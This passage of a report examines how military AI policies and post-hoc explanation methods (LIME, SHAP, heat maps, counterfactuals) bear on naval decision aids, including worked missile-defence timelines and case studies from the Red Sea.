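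In the memorandum's provision on accountability, Trump makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met. The obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, so the provision is narrower than the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests when it describes the memorandum as preserving clear accountability under the chain of command. Commanders would remain accountable for attacks without the memorandum, under military law and the law of armed conflict.

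Trump also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the department has published an update. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, and points to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Any update matters for decision aids because the directive covers some of them through its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. If a revised definition left out software that only prioritises targets, the rule about understandable interfaces would no longer apply to that software.

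The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine for selecting targets in April, without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Unlike an officer who approves the software's recommendations, one who monitors it has to notice an impending mistake in time to stop it, and an explanation that arrives with the result may come too late.

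### The Navy's own strategy

The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), released on 14 July, announced that acting secretary Hung Cao had signed a data and AI strategy for the Navy and Marine Corps, effective immediately. The seven-page document contains more than a dozen instructions, including one to set up an "AI War Council" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Decoder reports that the council would set priorities and approve in advance how the rules on sharing data and deploying software should change in wartime. It also reports that the strategy adopts Hegseth's judgement about speed and imperfect alignment.

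The Navy intends to measure its progress by "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to producing a military response or adaptation. A shorter time could mean that a ship quickly receives a model trained to recognise a new type of drone. But time spent checking whether the model confuses the drone with a civil aircraft would make the score worse, even if the check found this error. A programme manager judged mainly on this number would have little reason to pay for explanations.

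MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* lists the strategy's six areas of work, which include accelerating operational AI, improving data and streamlining governance. None of the six is about explanation, but two of the tasks could improve traceability. The Navy plans to have an authoritative registry of its AI products by the end of December 2026, and in the following quarter it plans to demonstrate the transfer of operating data from the field to its central systems. *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy also wants to capture data from sensors, weapons and platforms automatically instead of discarding them. The Navy wants these data so that it can learn faster, but an investigator could use them too if the ship also stored the model's outputs and version number.

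The clearest recent American rule on traceability covers software development. An instruction that took effect on 8 September requires Pentagon software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes the aim as "risk assessment and traceability of AI-driven components". The instruction does not require a ship to record which model advised the TAO, but it shows that the department can write a specific requirement for records.

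### NATO, Britain, the European Union and India

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 comes closest to using the language of explanation. Under its principle of "Explainability and Traceability", AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The principle also mentions review methods, sources and procedures, as well as testing at NATO or national level. It covers decision aids but does not require a system to give reasons for each output. Allies' commitment to the principle is political, so a sailor or a civilian could not take a government to court for breaching it.

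The British Ministry of Defence's ethical principles, published in 2022, require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and that designers build in the means for them to do so. JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in November 2024, turns the principles into instructions for the people who develop, buy and use its AI. It binds the Royal Navy as internal policy. Because the British principle mentions outputs, it gives an officer a better basis than the American "traceable" principle does for demanding useful information on the screen. The officer still could not insist on a particular type of explanation, because a project team might argue that training and a confidence level were enough.

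The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its transparency rule requires high-risk civil systems to come with enough information for users to interpret an output and use it appropriately. Naval officers have asked for something similar. A company selling vessel-recognition software to navies and civilian operators might have to consider the Act for its civilian customers, but the warship version would be exempt.

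Outside the Western alliances, India issued a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024. Transparency is one of its five principles, alongside reliability, safety, fairness and privacy. The framework is guidance for all three services, so it does not show that the Indian Navy has its own position on explaining recommendations in combat.

### International talks

Governments have discussed military AI as a whole at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" under which relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. The blueprint is not legally binding, but it applies to decision aids and is one of the few international texts to connect explanation with outputs. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of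 the 85 countries attending endorsed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not.

The talks in Geneva receive more attention, but they do not cover decision aids that leave the choice to an officer. States are negotiating there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their AI discussions concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

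The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the convention decides by consensus.

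Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might do little for officers who receive advice from software. If a TAO approved every recommendation within two seconds, the software could influence the attack almost as much as an autonomous weapon would, yet a human would still formally have chosen the target. The ICRC's warning about rubber stamps applies to this situation. Negotiators could try to cover it by defining how much human judgement is enough, but compliance would be much harder to verify than whether a weapon has an approval button.

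The table sets out what each text means for a decision aid on a warship.

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it cover advice? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States and individuals | Yes, through the officer's duties | Verification and precautions; lawyers infer a need to understand the tool |
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Defense Department, as policy | Yes | Staff understanding and auditable records |
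| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department, as policy | Only as part of a weapon system | An interface that trained operators understand |
| White House memorandum, June 2026 | National security agencies | Yes | Reliability, control, testing and training |
| Department of War strategy, January 2026 | The department | Yes | Rapid deployment; no explanation |
| Navy strategy, July 2026 | US Navy and Marine Corps | Yes | Faster learning, more data and a registry; no stated goal of explanation |
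| NATO principles | Allies, politically | Yes | General explainability and traceability |
| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence | Yes | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, for exclusively military systems | No | Nothing |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Nobody; a political pledge | Yes | Staff able to understand, explain and trace outputs |
| Geneva talks | Nobody yet | No | States have not agreed |

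### How much does "appropriate" require?

The American, NATO and British principles all depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Critics object that such principles are too vague to enforce. A contractor could supply a manual, a confidence score or a chart and claim that users had an appropriate understanding. The ministry that wrote the principle would usually judge that claim, and it might already have spent heavily on the software.

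Defenders of general wording reply that it lets the requirement vary with the use. An operator facing a missile may need one word and a warning that a sensor has failed, while a maintenance officer can spend an afternoon examining the records behind a predicted engine fault. Requiring a full explanation of every output would clutter the operator's screen, and it might keep a navy from using an accurate neural network to find mines, even where divers or a second sonar could check the result.

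The defenders are right that one detailed rule would not suit all of these tools, but their reply assumes that someone will decide what is appropriate for each one and write it into the contract in a form that testers can check. "Feasible", a term in the law of armed conflict, is no more precise than "appropriate", but it is useful because legal advisers, investigators and sometimes courts apply it to particular attacks. No comparable outside body interprets the ethical principles, and that matters more when officials are under orders to move quickly. It is obvious when a programme manager misses Hegseth's 30-day target, but skimping on "appropriate understanding" may not be discovered until a crew makes a mistake.

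## How much time does a crew have for an explanation?

A crew defending against a fast missile may have a few seconds for an explanation, while the same crew can spend days watching a suspicious fishing boat. A navy has to know how much time a decision allows before it can decide how long an explanation should be.

### A sea-skimming missile, second by second

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first see it is roughly

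4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. Take a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, which are illustrative figures, like the speeds that follow. The formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. One flying at 800 metres a second takes about 35.

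The crew cannot use all of this time, because the ship has to hit the missile well before it arrives. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) warns that debris from an intercept too close to the ship can damage it. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The slower missile reaches that distance after 75 seconds and the faster one after 28.

The ship's own missile also takes time to reach its target. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010) lists the Evolved Sea Sparrow, a short-range interceptor on American destroyers, at Mach 3.5 with a range of 1.5 to 18.5 km. Even at full speed from launch, it would take about 4 seconds to fly 5 km, so it must leave the ship within 71 seconds of the slower missile's appearance, or within 24 seconds of the faster one's.

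Before the launch, the radar must confirm that it has a real object, the crew must identify it, an officer must give the order and the weapon must get ready. When HMS Diamond, a British destroyer, shot down a drone in January 2024, one sailor tracked the drone, and once the team had determined that it was a threat, the decision to fire passed to the air warfare officer, according to the Royal Navy (2024).

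Public figures for these steps are scarce. Ousborne wrote that radar upgrades would cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. In a textbook example, Boord and Hoffman assume 10 seconds between detecting a missile and launching against it. The table divides those 10 seconds among the radar, the order and the weapon, and adds a guess of another 10 seconds for identification.

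| Time in seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 35 |
| Latest launch for a hit at 5 km | 71 | 24 |
| Track confirmation | −3 | −3 |
| Identification | −10 | −10 |
| Order to fire | −3 | −3 |
| Weapon reaction | −4 | −4 |
| **Left over** | **51** | **4** |

Suppose the decision aid shows the officer this message: "Probably hostile because it is flying five metres above the sea at 800 metres a second toward this ship, with no IFF reply. Its radar emissions match a known missile. Only one radar is tracking it. Nobody has seen it." These 40 words take 10 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The software also needs time to compute the message, and the officer needs time to think about it.

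Against the slower missile, the officer could read the message and still have about 40 seconds left. Against the faster one, he would be less than halfway through it when the ship had to launch the interceptor. Four seconds is enough time to read 16 words at most, so the explanation would have to be something like "low, fast, inbound, no IFF" rather than a paragraph.

These results depend heavily on how far away the missile is when the radar detects it. At half the distance, the crew would have about 5 seconds left against the slower missile and could not finish the steps in time against the faster one. CIMSEC, a naval think tank, describes 20 live-fire exercises in which the environment changed the range at which a US Navy radar began tracking a target by as much as a factor of three to four. An early-warning aircraft, however, can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon and give the crew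 more time.

A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time from first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it at less than a minute. That agrees with the table's figure for the faster missile and is somewhat shorter than its figure for the slower one.

A crew might also need the 51 seconds for a second shot if the first one misses, so that time isn't really spare. Boord and Hoffman calculate that a missile at Mach 1 comes 3.43 km closer in 10 seconds, which is how much closer it could get while the crew reads one message.

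Having enough time doesn't guarantee that a crew will use it well. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired an Exocet missile at the frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles, about two minutes before impact. According to the timeline in Station HYPO, a naval history blog, the lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. With a minute left, the crew was still radioing the pilot. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the tactical action officer. The attack killed 37 sailors. Two minutes would have been enough to read several explanations, but decision support software would first have had to warn the crew about the missile.

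### What crews in the Red Sea have said

The Houthis began attacking ships in and around the Red Sea in late 2023, and officers who fought there have described their decision times to reporters. Most were talking about ballistic missiles, which come down from a great height. The horizon hides them for less time than it hides sea-skimming missiles, but they are very fast.

In an early 2024 *60 Minutes* broadcast (transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*), Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot down a Houthi missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of USS Mason, gave the same figure and said that his ship could see the missiles one to two minutes out. Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney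 as saying it took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. The BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* reports that the ship's executive officer told reporters the crew had two minutes to react to a launch.

These figures probably measure different things. The two minutes seem to cover the missile's whole approach, while the 9 to 15 seconds are what the captain has left after the rest of the crew has detected the missile and worked out where it is going. None of the officers gave recorded timings. Cooper and Smith also gave the same range in the same broadcast, so they may have been repeating a figure that the Navy uses in briefings. But even if the captain had twice as long, a 40-word explanation would take up at least a third of that time.

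The crew often decides not to fire. On one night when the BBC was aboard Diamond, the Houthis launched four ballistic missiles, none of which directly threatened the ship. After the first launch, the crew followed the missile's path and lowered the alarm from red to yellow and then white. A decision aid could help with a message such as "will fall ten miles astern", which takes little more than a second to read and gives the officer a reason to hold fire.

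A crew has less time for each explanation when it faces several tracks at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle* (2024) reports that on 9 January 2024, several warships and American carrier jets shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. Diamond shot down seven of the drones, according to the BBC. Forty words about each of those 21 objects would take three and a half minutes to read. Drones are slower than missiles, and a crew can share the reading, but the time shrinks quickly if one officer has to approve every shot. If five of the slower missiles from the table arrived together, that officer would have about 10 seconds for each, just enough to read the five messages but not to think about them.

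An attacker can arrange this. Ousborne noted in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were already promoting missiles that could arrive almost simultaneously. A mix of threats can also be hard to handle. In May 2026, Iran attacked three American destroyers with missiles, drones and small boats during one transit of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026).

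### Slower decisions

Diamond's crew also had a much slower decision to make on the voyage the BBC joined. They tracked a suspicious fishing vessel in the Gulf of Aden for several days. The vessel had been flying an Iranian flag, but the British declared it stateless, which gave them a legal basis for a search. Royal Marines secured it, and the search team found nothing illicit. If a decision aid had recommended boarding the vessel, the captain would have had time to read several pages of reasons, check its past movements and ask a lawyer about the flag.

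Submarine hunting can be slow as well. A crew may follow a faint sonar contact for hours, and a second operator can review the same sounds and disagree with the software. If the submarine fires a torpedo, the crew may then have a few minutes or less. Mine hunters often collect sonar images first and then send a diver or a camera to inspect suspicious objects, so an analyst can go back to an image the software marked. Staff ashore who plan operations usually have hours or days. They can check a plan's assumptions about fuel or weather, change them and compare the results.

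Explanation requirements should therefore depend on how long the officer has to decide, which can change within a single task. A single standard for all naval AI would fit badly. If it required 40 words before every decision, crews facing a fast missile would have to ignore them or fire too late. Planners with two days to choose a course of action might get only a coloured label if the standard accepted one everywhere.

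The time available also varies within air defence. The crew of Vincennes had about seven minutes to assess the Iranian airliner, far longer than Smith says he has against a ballistic missile. The urgency of missile defence is a poor reason to leave explanations out of software that identifies aircraft.

### Explaining before and after the fight

One proposal is to give crews the explanation before and after a fight and show only a short cue during it. The National Academies committee recommended a similar approach for people under a heavy workload.

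Combat systems already work partly this way. Their crews enter "doctrine", meaning settings that determine how the system will treat certain kinds of track. Ousborne wanted operators to tailor the system with doctrine set beforehand, because identification and the rules of engagement were so complex that it was unwise to work everything out during an attack. In a scenario from 2001, Whitely describes a commander who routinely has his ships practise their quick-reaction air-defence doctrine. When an aircraft leaves the stream of commercial traffic, its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". A crew that had practised with such a rule would know what the change meant without reading an explanation.

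Teaching a crew how a system rates aircraft is easier with written rules than with a learned model. An instructor can show the crew the rule about leaving an airlane, but nobody can list every combination of speed, height and bearing that would change a neural network's rating. The crew can still learn where the network tends to fail by running it on hundreds of recorded tracks in training. They might find, for example, that it overrates aircraft from one stretch of coast. The captain could then require a second source before anyone acted on a high rating for an aircraft from that direction.

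During the fight, the screen would show the rating, a few words about the main reason and any warning about the data. An officer with more time could open a longer explanation. Afterwards, the crew could replay the recorded data, see what the network had computed and change the settings if necessary. In a long campaign, reviewing one attack also helps the crew prepare for the next. Carney had 51 engagements in six months, according to Stancy, an average of one every several days. But if somebody updated the model between attacks, the crew might be learning about a version that was no longer running.

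Robertson's account supports much of this approach. He said his crew's actions had become instinctive and that they had followed their "pre-planned responses". Task & Purpose quotes him as saying he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, watch teams and systems, and a crew has to build that confidence before an attack. In *The Price of Doubt*, Jackson (2026) credited American ships with a near-perfect record of intercepting Iranian cruise missiles, drones and small boats. But that record shows only how rarely a crew lets a real threat through, not how often it would fire at something harmless.

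Robertson also said that every interaction was "completely different" from the others. If so, a crew that sees only a cue cannot question a case that differs from those it has rehearsed. This matters very little against the 800-metre-a-second missile, since nobody could question much in four seconds. It could be fatal with an unidentified aircraft several minutes away, when the crew would have time to question what it was seeing.

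The night Gettysburg fired on American jets shows how hard it is to recognise such a case. The crew expected cruise missiles, and two approaching aircraft seemed to match. According to TWZ, the second jet was about a minute behind the first, long enough to read a short explanation several times. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

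If the ship had carried a learned model, its designers could have added a warning for tracks that differ from the training data. That warning might not have appeared that night, because an aircraft with no IFF reply near a carrier under attack could look much like the hostile tracks in that data. The information that set the aircraft apart was in the carrier's flight schedule. A crew member can read "Two of our aircraft have not landed" in less than two seconds, but the software could have shown that message only if somebody had connected it to the schedule before the fight.

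## How are a learned model's outputs explained afterwards, and can the result be trusted?

A neural network does not store reasons for its outputs, so an officer cannot look them up, even with hours to spare. Its input is a set of numbers, such as a track's height and speed or the brightness of every point in a sonar image. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs match the labels on the training data. Nobody decides what the values in the middle layers should represent, and most do not correspond to anything an officer has a word for.

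Even a small network's weights don't readily explain its outputs. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) trained what they call a compact network to tell cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships apart by their underwater noise. It has about 157,000 weights, while a standard network they compared it with has 11.17 million. An engineer could print out all 157,000, but each weight takes effect only in combination with many others, so no single weight would explain why a particular recording was classified as a tug.

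Post-hoc methods explain a learned model's output by studying how it depends on the input. Some change the input and record how the output changes, while others trace the output back through the network's layers. Either way, the explanation has to be short enough to read, so it leaves out most of what the network computed.

### LIME: a simple model around one output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose a network labels a sonar image of the seabed "mine". LIME then works as follows:

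1. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes several hundred copies of the image and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the score for "mine".
4. It gives each copy a closeness value, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's score from the patches that are present, using only a few patches, such as ten.
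6. It highlights the patches that raise the predicted score most.

The fit in step 5 makes the following total as small as possible, added up over all the copies:

closeness × (network's score − weighted sum's score)².

The weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network near this one image. It is faithful only if the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum there. Ribeiro and his co-authors point out that the software can measure how badly the surrogate fits and show this to the user, and a navy could easily ask for that. Some reasons cannot appear in the result. They give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no single patch is responsible. A sonar classifier could similarly depend on the graininess of the whole picture, which might differ from one make of sonar to another.

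LIME is most useful when it shows that a model is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and his co-authors tried it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

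In *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification*, Basha and Nambiar (2025) similarly found that LIME often highlighted the texture of the seabed instead of the object in a sonar image. Their network classified images as ships, planes, mines, human bodies or bare seafloor with an accuracy of 0.99. They retrained it to keep its internal representations of objects far from those of bare seafloor. Accuracy stayed at 0.99, and the highlighted patches moved towards the objects.

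This finding is useful, but it does not show that the retrained network would do better at sea. Basha and Nambiar judged the change in the highlighting by eye, and their test images came from the same collections as the training images. The original network was already nearly perfect on those test images, and the largest improvement, for planes, was from 81 correct out of 84 to 83. An unfamiliar seabed would be a much better test. In *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) drew on operational mine hunting and reported that automated recognition degrades rapidly in difficult environments. Their remedy was to measure how hard the seabed makes the task while the underwater vehicle is still on its mission. A mine hunter might find that measure more useful than a highlighted patch, although it shows the system's limits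 without explaining any single output.

An earlier sonar study shows how hard the highlighting can be to interpret. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) combined 2,989 public images in six classes, and its network reached 98.21% accuracy on the test set. In an image of a sunken plane, the highlighted patches covered the tail, the nose and parts of the wings. In examples of a mine, a fish and a human body, the patches missed the object, although the network had scored 100% on all three classes in testing.

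Either the network was using something other than the object, or LIME had failed to find what it was using, and the pictures alone don't show which. Natarajan and Nambiar blame the network and its training data. They had only 34 images of human bodies, which they expanded to 498 by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. They did this before dividing the images into training and test sets, so altered copies of the same picture could have ended up in both, which would make the test too easy.

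An explanation took 5 to 6 seconds with 100 altered copies of an image and 53 to 67 seconds with 1,000. One run took 150 seconds in all. An analyst reviewing mine-hunting images can wait that long, but a crew with four seconds to spare against a fast missile cannot. The crew's software would be much quicker, though, because it would rate a few numbers about a track instead of a whole image.

### SHAP: sharing out a threat score

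The other widely used method, SHAP, divides a score among the features that produced it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named it after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the amount by which they raise the score as the winnings.

An invented network rates how threatening an aircraft is from three features: (A) it is closing fast, (B) it has not replied to IFF, and (C) it is outside the air corridor. The table gives the network's score for each combination.

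| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| A | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

An aircraft with all three features scores 0.9, which is 0.8 more than an aircraft with none. The Shapley method divides this 0.8 among the features by adding them one at a time and recording how much each raises the score. The increase can depend on the order. B raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.3), but by 0.4 if it comes second, after A (from 0.3 to 0.7). A feature's Shapley value is its average increase over every possible order.

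| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.333** | **0.333** | **0.133** |

The three averages add up to 0.8. The general formula reaches the same result without listing the orders. For a feature *i* among *n* features, it is

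φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the subset and *v* is the score. For feature A this gives

⅓(0.3 − 0.1) + ⅙(0.7 − 0.3) + ⅙(0.4 − 0.2) + ⅓(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.333.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up feature contributions in this way, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The contributions plus the score with no features must equal the model's score. A missing feature must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature matters more, that feature's contribution must not fall.

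SHAP explains the score without checking whether the input is correct, and none of these conditions requires it to. The missing IFF reply gets 0.333 whether a hostile pilot has switched off his transponder or the aircraft is friendly and the ship's own IFF is faulty, as it was on Gettysburg.

The number is also easy to misuse. The table shows that the network would rate the aircraft 0.4 without B, but a TAO who distrusts the IFF might subtract 0.333 from 0.9 and conclude that the rating would be 0.57. A and B each add 0.2 alone but 0.6 together, and SHAP splits the extra 0.2 between them. The display would therefore not show how the two combine, or that A's contribution would fall from 0.333 to 0.2 if the aircraft had answered IFF.

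### The cost of the calculation

A set of *n* features has 2 to the power *n* subsets, so three features have eight subsets and 20 features, just over the 18 cues that air-defence officers use, have 1,048,576. The software would have to score every subset for every track at each update. With 50 tracks and one update a second, it would run the network more than 52 million times a second.

In practice, software approximates the Shapley values. The simplest method averages over a random sample of feature orders, which leaves some sampling error, so two features with nearly equal shares might swap ranks between updates even though nothing about the aircraft has changed. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted sum as LIME does but chooses the closeness values so that the result approaches the Shapley values. It needs fewer runs of the network for similar accuracy. Deep SHAP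 works backwards through the layers of a neural network and combines the shares calculated for each small part. It is faster still, but it treats the network as if it were simpler than it is. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its use for a drone's guidance system, whose depth images have far too many inputs for the exact calculation.

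### Heat maps, from ship noise to the periscope

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that mattered most to the output. Grad-CAM makes one from one of the network's last layers, which holds a set of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. It calculates how much a small increase in each grid would raise the score for a label such as "tanker", then adds the grids together, weighted by those amounts, and enlarges the result to cover the picture. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works even if the manufacturer keeps the network secret.

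Soti and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to spectrograms, which are images of how strong each frequency in a sound is over time. The network's "passenger ship" outputs depended mostly on very low frequencies, its "tug" outputs mostly on low to middle frequencies, and its "tanker" outputs on a broad range. An acoustics expert could compare these patterns with what is known about engine and propeller noise.

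However, they made the maps only from recordings that the network had classified correctly. The network's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.71 on recordings outside its training data. It therefore made many mistakes, and a certifier would most want to examine those cases.

The same researchers had scored 0.99 with another small network on ShipsEar, an older collection. They distrusted the result because they could not tell whether clips from one recording had ended up in both the training and the test data. *UniqueShip* (2026) reports that ready-made divisions of ship-noise data typically have this kind of leak, and that accuracy drops sharply when no vessel appears in both sets. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) warns that a network can also learn to tell two collections apart if the ship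 noise comes from one and the background noise from the other.

A heat map may not reveal any of this. If a network has memorised one tanker's engine, the map will mark that engine's frequencies and look sensible. Even the score of 0.71 may be too high, because Soti and colleagues split their data by recording rather than by ship. With 609 recordings of only 265 vessels, the same ship could appear in both the training and test data.

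Researchers have also tried to explain networks that classify radar images, although *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) notes that interpretability has not always been a central concern in that field. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, a 2023 paper on radar target recognition, uses Shapley values to measure how much a network relies on the clutter around a target. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six kinds of heat map on radar images of container ships, bulk carriers, tankers and aircraft. Grad-CAM sometimes marked the background, which the paper attributes to the way radar forms images. The paper recommends a new method that marks the target more clearly. But if the network was using the background, Grad-CAM's maps were accurate, and a map that marked only the target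 would hide the network's fault.

The most detailed naval scenario is in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It describes a hypothetical submarine on a surveillance mission. Software detects three vessels in the periscope's 360-degree picture. It labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third, so it puts a red box around that vessel and warns the officer. When the officer asks for an analysis, two heat maps appear. The one for "military" marks something on the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

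To show that this is technically realistic, the white paper presents real RISE heat maps for one photograph of a whaling boat, chosen for the purpose. The classifier distinguished 20 types of vessel. Its highest score was 28% for "training ship", a civilian type, followed by 20% for "patrol boat", a military type. The harpoon raised the military score, while the rigging raised the civilian score.

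The screens are mock-ups and the scenario reports no test with an officer, so its claim that the software shortens the time needed for a responsible decision is untested. The scenario also overstates the heat map's contribution. Both labels were wrong, apparently because the training data contained no whaling boats, and the map only showed the officer where to look. He recognised the harpoon himself, and a good zoom lens might have been enough. He looked because of the low-confidence warning, but a network can assign high confidence to a kind of vessel that was not in its training data, and an officer shown "patrol boat, 95%" might never have opened the heat maps.

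### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the combat system labels any aircraft that scores 0.5 or more "hostile", and an aircraft scores 0.9. If it had replied to IFF, it would have scored 0.4 and not been labelled hostile. Being inside the air corridor would have lowered its score only to 0.7, so it would still have been labelled hostile. The screen could therefore show "not hostile if it had answered IFF", which takes about two seconds to read and suggests useful actions such as interrogating the aircraft again or checking the equipment.

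Unlike a surrogate, this explanation is easy to verify, because an engineer can make the change and run the network again. It would also have kept the TAO from mistakenly subtracting 0.333. But there is often more than one counterfactual. The aircraft would also have scored 0.4 if it had not been closing fast, so somebody has to decide which of the two the officer sees. With images the method can be useless, because the smallest change that turns "mine" into "rock" may be slight changes to scattered pixels that no person would notice.

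Software can also justify an output by showing similar past cases. For a sonar contact labelled "mine", it would find the three training images whose values in the network's middle layers are closest to the new image's, and display them with their labels. Sonar operators can compare pictures without learning any mathematics, and they may notice that a label is wrong. For the whaling boat, the nearest images would have shown other kinds of vessel, and an officer might well have seen that none matched.

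Nearest-match explanations can mislead because they depend on the network's own measure of similarity. Basha and Nambiar's original network mixed up images of bare seafloor with images of ships, mines and planes. For a new image labelled a mine, its nearest match might have been a picture with the same sand and no mine. An alert operator would learn something from that, but a match that happened to contain a mine would look convincing even if the network had matched it on the sand.

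### Baselines, correlated features and disagreement

SHAP needs to know what the network would do without a feature, but a network cannot run with a gap in its input. The software has to fill the gap with a typical value, called a baseline, and the choice can reverse the explanation. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, and if the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's contribution as

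weight × (value − average value).

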